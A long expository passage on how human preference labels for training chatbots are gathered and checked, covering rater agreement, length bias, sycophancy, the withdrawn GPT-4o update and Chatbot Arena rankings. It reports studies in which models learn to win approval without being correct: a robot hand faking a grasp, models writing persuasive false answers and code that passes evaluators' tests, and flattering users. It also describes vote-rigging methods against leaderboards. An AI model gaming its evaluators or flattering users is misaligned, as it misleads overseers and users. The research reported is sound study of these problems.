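The 2019 figures are lower partly because raters had four options. Corrected for chance, as in kappa, the researchers' 61% agreement becomes 0.48, about the same as 73% agreement on a choice between two. The raters' 38–46% becomes 0.17–0.28, close to the 0.26 in Anthropic's study. The paper's text and its table disagree about which pairs of people the 38% and 46% describe, so the table above gives the range.

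Agreement also depends on how similar the options are. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates of about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs and about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The 77% agreement between raters and researchers comes from one subset of the summaries, and the estimate for the whole training set is 73%. Anthropic's 63% would be lower if its dataset had included pairs on which the rater expressed only the weakest preference.

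OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other less often than the unscreened raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired from the same suppliers to test the finished model. The unscreened raters may have had easier comparisons. Another possible reason is that the screening tested for sensitivity to offensive text and agreement with the researchers, and two people who each match a researcher on 75% of pairs can still disagree with each other on many of them.

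### What 73% agreement implies

If every pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, 73% agreement means each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong about 7% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues collected data that allow a rough test. On a set of repeated comparisons, single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a three-way vote agreed with them 77% of the time. If raters and researchers are equally accurate, 72% agreement implies that each is right 83% of the time. A three-way vote should then be right about 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of pairs. The researcher's own mistakes account for most of the remaining disagreement, and even a perfect panel would match a researcher on only 83% of pairs.

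That close match makes it less likely that raters always agreed on 44% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. They would also have agreed on 72% of pairs that way, but a vote would not have helped.

However, the arithmetic doesn't show that the minority was mistaken, because it would be the same if 83% of people preferred one summary and 17% sincerely preferred the other. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary covers her worries about both the dresses and her bridesmaids, but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying dresses on. The other is accurate but mentions only that she might cry and cause offence. Four raters chose the first and three the second. It would be odd to call the minority's choice an error, since those three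 raters may have cared more about accuracy than coverage.

Agreement was higher after discussion, with the researchers agreeing on about 95% of the pairs they had talked over. Some had presumably missed something that a colleague pointed out, while others may have adopted a shared rule for weighing accuracy against coverage.

### New comparisons or repeated ones

Both of OpenAI's later teams collected only one label for most comparisons, although a majority vote of three labels could have cut the error rate by more than half. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to label as many pairs as possible, and Ouyang and colleagues cited cost.

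Suppose a team can afford 300 labels from raters who are right 84% of the time. If it asks about 300 pairs once each, it will get about 252 right labels and 48 wrong ones. If it asks about 100 pairs three times each and takes the majority vote, it will get about 93 right answers and 7 wrong ones. The second dataset is more accurate but covers only a third as many pairs. A reward model can tolerate some wrong labels because it learns patterns across many pairs. If raters usually prefer recipes that list quantities, a few mistakes among hundreds of recipes will have little effect on the model.

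Stiennon and colleagues' attempts to clean their data support this. Removing the raters who agreed least with others did not help the reward model, and removing low-confidence labels made it less accurate. Microsoft's researchers had similarly found that Picture This made better predictions when they kept the rounds in which players disagreed. But doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so tripling it would add less than two.

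When mistakes are random and the labels are for training, money is better spent on new comparisons than on labeling the same ones again. Repeated labels matter more in a test set. If single labels are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would appear wrong on 16% of pairs, and small differences between good models would be hard to see. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used the majority vote of three raters when they compared finished models.

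Some overlap is also needed to judge the raters, because Dawid and Skene's method cannot estimate anyone's error rate if no two people label the same item. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five different people, and Stiennon and colleagues kept their shared pool. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labels would also have let them identify the requests on which their contractors disagreed. They noted that the average preference may be the wrong target for such requests, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

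Neither labelling new pairs nor relabelling old ones removes a habit that most raters share. More labels of either kind from the 2019 freelancers would have reinforced the summariser's tendency to copy.

### Good results from noisy labels

The strongest evidence for these pipelines is how much the models improved. Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT model the same size as GPT-3 85% of the time. Training that version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

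InstructGPT was trained to please the contractors who supplied its training data, but unscreened raters who had supplied none of it preferred the model at about the same rate. In another test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. The models had therefore learned mostly shared preferences, at least among English speakers hired through the same two suppliers.

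GPT-3 was also a weak baseline. It had learned to continue text from the web, and often responded to an instruction with more instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Some of the improvement came from training on replies that contractors had written by hand, although raters liked the model even more after reinforcement learning on the comparisons.

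Anthropic's results suggest how noisy labels could produce a good model. On about 320 comparisons, its largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than its raters did. The difference is small, but if raters' mistakes are random, as in part of Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, a model trained on many people's choices could well be more reliable than any one person. The copying summariser is an example of what can happen when the mistakes are not random.

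### Where the method came from

Preference pipelines closely resemble the games and paid tasks of the 2000s, and there is good evidence of continuity in the workforce. Anthropic recruited raters on Mechanical Turk and wrote about them in crowdsourcing terms. Scale AI used hidden test questions in its work for OpenAI, after adapting its usual system to a subjective task. Screening tests, approval based on agreement and shared items for comparing workers were all already established practice. Stiennon and colleagues described their own website and their trained raters as an alternative to Mechanical Turk, so they knew that model and chose to depart from it.

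The mathematics has a different history. Christiano and colleagues traced their formula to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work, a rule for predicting choices developed by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and Elo's chess ratings. Psychologists had been turning paired comparisons into scales since the 1920s, when Louis Thurstone used them to measure attitudes. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used a closely related formula to predict how commuters would choose between cars, buses and trains. The four-way loss of 2019 has the same form as McFadden's formula. It divides e^(score) for the chosen option by the sum of e^(score) over all four.

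The idea of training a system on human judgments came from reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone's TAMER, from 2009, learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback. Akrour and colleagues learned one from people's comparisons between whole attempts at a task. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach, but they asked people to compare short clips instead of whole attempts. They took this method largely from a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which had tested it on simulated answers. The main contribution of Christiano and colleagues was to make the approach work with deep neural networks and real people.

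None of the OpenAI papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 cites the ESP game, Picture This or the research on Mechanical Turk. This earlier work could still have influenced them, since methods can spread through labelling companies and their workers without being cited. But a common source better explains the resemblance to Picture This. Stiennon and colleagues credited their reward model to earlier research on ranking search results from people's ratings and clicks. Microsoft had built Picture This for the same problem, and its researchers had used the same 1952 formula.

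## When models learn the raters' habits, 2017–2026

In 2017, OpenAI described using people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, so the reward model learned to score the pose highly, and training made the pose more common. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

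In the earlier systems, the people who supplied the labels gamed the scoring. The player who typed "bequeathing" for a postage stamp knew how the scoring worked and wanted the points. The robot hand learned its trick without any such motive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. A model can therefore learn to exploit the raters' blind spots even when the raters are honest and careful. Moving the camera would have exposed the hand's trick. Similar tricks are harder to see in text, because readers notice a reply's length and tone long before they find out whether its facts are right.

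### Longer answers

Chatbots usually write longer replies after RLHF, which may be useful because a longer reply can contain more information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained small Llama models from Meta on three sets of preferences: human judgments of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and machine-made preferences about conversations. On the general questions, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

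They then sorted the replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. If training had improved the replies in ways other than length, replies of the same length should have scored higher afterwards. Gains within bands made up only 2% of the total rise in reward for the general questions, 27% for conversations, and 53% for technical answers, where replies were already close to the length limit.

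Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored what the reply said:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

A reply of the target length scores 1, and a reply half as long scores 0.5. The table shows how often each method's replies beat the starting model's.

| Preferences | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight replies, no further training |
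|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical answers | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences, much as a program that never saw the pictures could match human players of the ESP game. The judges were AI models imitating human raters, and they may favour long replies themselves. But on the general questions, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and did better than the longest of eight replies, which averaged 141, so length alone does not explain its wins. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it wrote more by describing things in more detail.

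In all three datasets, the longer reply won only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length (0.55 to 0.72). When the researchers balanced the general-question data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to its training halved the correlation with length without reducing accuracy, so the data also contained information besides length.

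Some leaderboards now correct for length. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists controls for length and style among the safeguards of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of chatbot replies. The usual method adds the difference in length between the two replies as a variable in the kind of logistic regression that Microsoft used for Picture This. A model's score then excludes the part of its success that length would predict. This correction discounts useful detail as well as padding, because both make a reply longer.

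### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined what raters overlook. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by models, while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

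The workers were paying attention. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including replies that belonged to a different request, and workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But workers also marked more factual errors in the misplaced replies, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that workers quickly formed an overall impression, which influenced their answers to the specific questions.

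In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They checked a subset of the replies themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Workers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious replies. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard, but this reversal is hard to explain without an effect of tone.

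Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could therefore teach a chatbot to sound sure of itself. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. That is only one model, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used questions with known answers and hid those answers from the evaluators. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators hired through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, computing students had ten minutes to decide whether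 a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes for one and on judgments of the same kind of task for the other. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

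| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. Evaluators had not become lazier. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Evaluators in the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Bonuses had likewise done little for Mechanical Turk workers who could not make out a speaker's accent.

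Before training, the reading model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator thought of, even though those tests were not used in training. Its code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the problem's full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

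The programming reward was designed to resemble a hurried evaluator, so that result partly reflects the design. But the reward's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. In the reading task, passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than the roughly 4,000 that Llama 2 can process at once, so the model may have had more room to improve its arguments than its understanding. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the main cause.

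Current models would get more of these questions right, so raters would have fewer wrong answers to approve. The experiment is still relevant to work that raters cannot check in the time they have.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

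To see whether raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the features to predict the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

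Training can greatly magnify an effect of that size. OpenAI's text pipelines use a drift penalty of strength β. Under that penalty, total reward is highest when each reply's new probability is its old probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities total 100%. Suppose that a flattering reply beats an equally good plain one 56% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.24. If β is 0.05, the odds of a flattering reply are multiplied by e^(0.24/0.05), or about 120. A model that flattered users in 10% of its replies would then do so in 93%.

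Real training usually stops before this point, and other features can have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in practice. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when they generated 32 replies and kept the one Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes than unselected replies did.

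*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive reply supporting the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to someone else, so their mistakes probably came from a lack of knowledge rather than from enjoying the flattery.

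Two studies from autumn 2026 make human preferences look less important as a cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had an AI model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims.

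The datasets differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters had written the requests themselves, so they were often judging whether a chatbot should have contradicted them.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of openly documented models. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one family, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more in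 a later stage that rewarded checkable answers, from 82% to 93.5%.

These models were trained directly on chosen and rejected replies, without reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the result may not apply to every chatbot. Developers also often have existing models write the example replies, which may therefore contain earlier raters' habits. Even so, the study weakens the claim that raters' preferences are the main source of sycophancy. It also shows that preference training did little to remove sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had observed that a reward model that strongly penalized flattery should have trained it out.

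### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

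OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models, whose inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points when a profile matching the user came just before the message.

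Unlike paid raters who compare replies, users who click thumbs-up decide for themselves when to rate, and they judge replies to their own messages. They also usually see only one reply, so they may not notice flattery that a plainer reply beside it might make obvious.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had the same weakness as the training signal. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests and promised to block releases over such concerns even when user tests looked good.

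This account comes from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. The company did not report results from removing only the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena drew this period's best-known volunteer crowd. A visitor types any request and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one reply, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in the site's first nine months. The voters' reward was free use of the models, whichever way they voted.

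The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and puts the scores on the scale used in chess. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win 52%.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge some of the same contests, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. The students agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time, and with each other 79% of the time in one set of contests and 90% in the other. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But they had chosen lopsided contests. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 81% of the time, and one student did so 89% of the time. If there were no ties, two people with those leanings would agree on 75% of contests by chance, slightly more than the 73% observed. In the other three comparisons between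 voters and students, agreement was only 5 to 12 points above chance.

The ranking can still be accurate if the voters' mistakes are random, but the voters seem to share some of them. Both students favoured the stronger model more often than the voters did, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the voters' extra disagreement to mistakes such as overlooking factual errors.

Voters can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses repeated verdicts on fixed versions of models to argue that people's standards have risen.

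### Entering many models and keeping the best

A high rank is good publicity, which gives AI companies a reason to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. LMArena, as the site's operators were then called, said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said it would add the publicly released version and tighten its rules.

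Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had been privately testing many models on the site. They counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March. A company could then publish only the version that scored best. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

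"The Leaderboard Illusion" showed the effect of chance by secretly entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but a company could have kept the higher score.

Researchers disagree about how much a company gains by testing many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a rebuttal, simulated 50 identical entries and found a negligible gain. It argued that the original researchers' result depended entirely on how much variation they had assumed.

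Both sides could be right about different kinds of variation. If the versions are identical and a margin of 20 points corresponds to a typical error of 10, the best of 20 will score about 19 points too high on average. That advantage shrinks as new votes arrive, as the operators argued. But if the versions really differ in their appeal to voters, with a typical spread of 25 points, the best of 20 will be about 47 points above average and will stay there, because the company has found the version voters like most. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on how closely those preferences match quality.

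Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Companies could use the requests to learn what Arena's visitors tend to ask. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena requests, with little benefit on other tasks.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state openly that every company may test several versions, and to mark which models it had retired. By April 2026, Arena, as LMArena was now called, required companies to confirm in writing that the model they tested was the one they would release. Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two differ, and treats scores from early testing as preliminary at launch. These rules address the kind of substitution that caused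 the Llama 4 dispute. Singh and colleagues had also wanted every private score published permanently, but LMArena said it would rank only publicly released models.

### Rigging the votes

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but software can often recognise a model from its writing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack to promote a model ranked 129th. With perfect recognition, the attack needed 126 votes to raise the model one place and 1,246 to raise it fifty. When the software was right 90% of the time, those numbers rose to 136 and 1,383.

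An attacker must wait for the right model to appear, though. Min and colleagues calculated that with more than 190 models on the site, any one of them would appear in about 1% of contests, so gaining a single place could take over 10,000 visits. They found a faster method that uses votes on other contests, which also affect a model's rank because all the scores come from one calculation. If the attacker's model is just behind a rival, the attacker can vote against the rival when it meets a third model. This lowers the rival's score and can let the attacker's model overtake it. In simulations on 1.7 million past votes, only hundreds of rigged votes were needed to improve a model's rank this way.

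*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that rankings were also vulnerable to companies that enter models strategically and to people who choose requests strategically. These studies simulated attacks on past votes instead of attacking the live site. *Leaderboard Hacking* acknowledges that rigging a larger leaderboard would probably take more votes and that its main results assume the attacker can identify the models. Arena also looks for suspicious voters. In a trial on 25 known abusers and 25 ordinary users, the stricter setting of its method flagged 13 of the abusers and one ordinary user.

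Arena has far more votes than any of these attacks involved, but volume protects it less than it protected reCAPTCHA. To corrupt a word in reCAPTCHA, attackers had to outvote people who could all read the same printed letters. On Arena, the leading models may be almost equally popular, so a few votes can decide their order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. They chose the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would rarely change the top model.

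### Quick approval, with and without a partner

In both the ESP Game and the rating of model replies, honest people under time pressure reward what they can recognise quickly. ESP players typed "green" for a lawn because a partner was likely to type it too. Raters have approved copied sentences, confident wording and long replies, partly because these are easier to notice than factual errors.

An Arena voter has no partner to match and gains nothing by guessing what other people prefer, so Arena's votes should be better evidence of personal opinion than Matchin players' guesses about a stranger's taste. But voters also gain nothing by checking facts, because Arena awards no points for it. Paying evaluators for accuracy may not prevent mistakes either, since those in Wen and colleagues' study had money at stake and were still misled.

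The larger difference is that the items now change in response to the judgments. The photographs in the ESP game stayed the same however players described them, but in RLHF, training keeps adjusting the model towards whatever replies raters approve. A measurement of raters' accuracy can therefore go out of date. In the reading task with task-specific judgments, Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong about the original model's answers 43% of the time, and about its answers after training 59% of the time.

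Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did for Pong, helps when raters can see what has gone wrong. The raters judging the robot hand first needed a clearer view. By October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described a score for AI agents based on how often their command-line instructions failed, which does not depend on votes.

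## Checking preference data, 2022–2026

A chatbot sometimes answers a question by repeating it word for word. Nearly all raters will reject such a reply, so a majority vote gives the right label and the item makes a fair test question. But when a user asks whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model and the chatbot declines to take a side, careful raters may disagree about whether the reply is balanced or evasive.

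If 60% of people prefer the neutral reply, a majority vote of three raters will favour it 65% of the time, and a vote of 25 raters about 85% of the time. The extra votes would make the label more likely to be correct if the question had a right answer. Here they show what most people think, which may be worth knowing, but the stored label omits the 40% who disagree. Using the item as a test question would be worse, because the company would fail 40% of its careful raters. The remaining raters would agree more often, so the data would look better than before.

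Companies still need to know whether a rater is paying attention, and several recent papers on incentives address how to check this without an answer key.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges each pair of replies carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater chooses the first reply with probability *p*, the share of the population that prefers it. The company wants to estimate η.

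The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If the expert chooses the first reply with probability *q*, then

agreement with the expert = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

A careful rater agrees with the expert on about 90% of pairs when *p* and *q* are both 95%, but on only 52%, barely better than chance, when both are 60%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to check in four preference datasets. In three of them, even an ideal auditor who knew what share of people preferred each reply would need 100 to 500 labels per rater. The fourth required far fewer because most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly audit could mean checking several hundred of them. A company whose experts had time for that much checking could have them label the data instead.

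The proposed alternative is to show raters some pairs twice:

agreement with one's own earlier answer = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here δ allows for careful people who sometimes change their answer. With δ set to 0.02, the formulas give these agreement rates:

| Rater | With an expert, clear pairs | With an expert, close pairs | With own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 90.5% | 52% | 99% |
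| Careful on 80% of pairs | 82.4% | 51.6% | 89.2% |
| Always flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The self-comparison works equally well on close pairs because its formula does not contain *p*, but it assumes that someone who was careful the first time will be careful again. A rater who remembers the pair can repeat the earlier click, and one who always picks the longer reply will pass every time.

The method also depends on δ being small. Suppose careful raters have unsettled views on a topic and δ is 0.3. They will repeat their own answers 85% of the time, the same rate as raters with firm views who flip a coin on 29% of pairs. The company cannot tell from this rate which raters need a better incentive.

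### A bonus or a rate

Once a company can measure a rater's consistency, it can tie pay to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues analysed this with a principal–agent model, which economists use when an employer cannot observe a worker's effort. In the model, the rater chooses η by weighing pay against effort. Each extra dollar is worth slightly less to the rater than the last, which makes the rater averse to risk. Each further improvement in care takes more effort. The company gains from better labels, with diminishing returns.

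They compared two contracts. One pays a bonus if the rater gives matching answers on enough of *n* repeated pairs, while the other pays in proportion to the number of matches. The benchmark is what the company would earn if it could observe η directly. As *n* grows, the company's shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to

1/√(n log n) with a bonus, and 1/n with proportional pay.

Increasing the number of checks, *n*, from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. No contract can improve on proportional pay's rate of 1/*n*. These rates apply to large *n*, so they do not show which contract is better when a company makes only 20 checks.

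The bonus improves slowly as checks are added because raters adjust their effort. More checks make the result depend less on luck, so a rater can save effort by aiming closer to the pass mark. The rater still risks narrowly missing the bonus, and the company has to offer more money to make up for that risk. With proportional pay, every match is worth the same and there is no pass mark to aim for.

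The result depends on assumptions about raters. If raters could choose only a few fixed levels of effort, the shortfall with a bonus would shrink exponentially, as earlier theorists had proved. If they did not mind risk, proportional pay would reach the benchmark with any number of checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the theory with calculations and simulations, but real raters may not adjust their effort as finely as the theory assumes. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment, lowering the bonus target seemed to make little difference.

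### Choosing test questions for preferences

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar model to test questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company estimates a rater's effort from the answers and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The researchers proved that, for a broad class of statistical models, the variance in who passes shrinks at the 1/√(n log n) rate, again because raters adjust their effort to the test. The proof assumes that raters are risk-averse and can vary their effort continuously.

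They concluded that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they used a reward model to pick the pairs on which its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. Among the 10% of pairs the model was most confident about, it matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They suggest that experts then review the selection.

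An experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, compared these ordinary-looking test questions with the kind common in surveys, which tell the reader to select a particular option. For each kind, the researchers compared raters who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The difference in the two groups' accuracy on the other pairs was larger with the ordinary-looking questions. This makes sense because a rater can notice an instruction to click the first option without reading either reply closely. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking questions are better at identifying accurate raters, not that they make raters more careful.

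Measuring accuracy also requires correct labels for the other pairs. A check question should have a nearly certain answer and resemble the rest of the work, but in a dataset about contested values, a question with such an answer would not resemble the rest. Choosing the questions with a reward model adds another risk. If the model scores long replies too highly, its predictions will be most confident for pairs in which the longer reply also looks better, and raters who simply choose the longer reply will pass.

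### Estimating whether users are paying attention

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their own question, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. A company cannot easily slip test questions into their conversations or ask them to judge the same replies again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with different models, A and B, and checking how often each user prefers the better model:

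P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness and μ is the share of comparisons that A would win if everyone paid attention. If μ is 74%, an attentive user should choose A about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and someone clicking at random about 25 times. If the models are equally good, both users should choose A about 25 times, so the method can't tell which of them was paying attention.

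The company has to estimate η from users' choices, but different values of η can produce the same choices. A user will choose A 60% of the time if they are fully attentive and μ is 60%, or if their η is 0.2 and μ is 100%. In their main analysis, Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and already known, perhaps from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. They then use an EM algorithm, the kind Dawid and Skene used to estimate doctors' error rates, to work out how attentiveness varies across users.

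Assuming a common μ can be unfair to users with unusual needs. Suppose A is better overall but B writes better poems. Someone who mostly asks for poems and carefully chooses the better one will look like a random clicker. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their requests into account.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users who each judged 50 pairs. They removed the 20% who seemed least attentive and trained a small language model directly on the remaining choices. In four combinations of dataset and user population, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by one to six percentage points. But a single reward model made the choice whenever a simulated user paid attention, so attentive users never differed in taste. The simulation therefore could not measure what is lost when the filter mistakes attentive people with different tastes for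 careless ones.

### Recording who prefers what

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record differences in taste. They used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a chatbot should behave. A pseudonymous ID links each person's answers to their later ratings.

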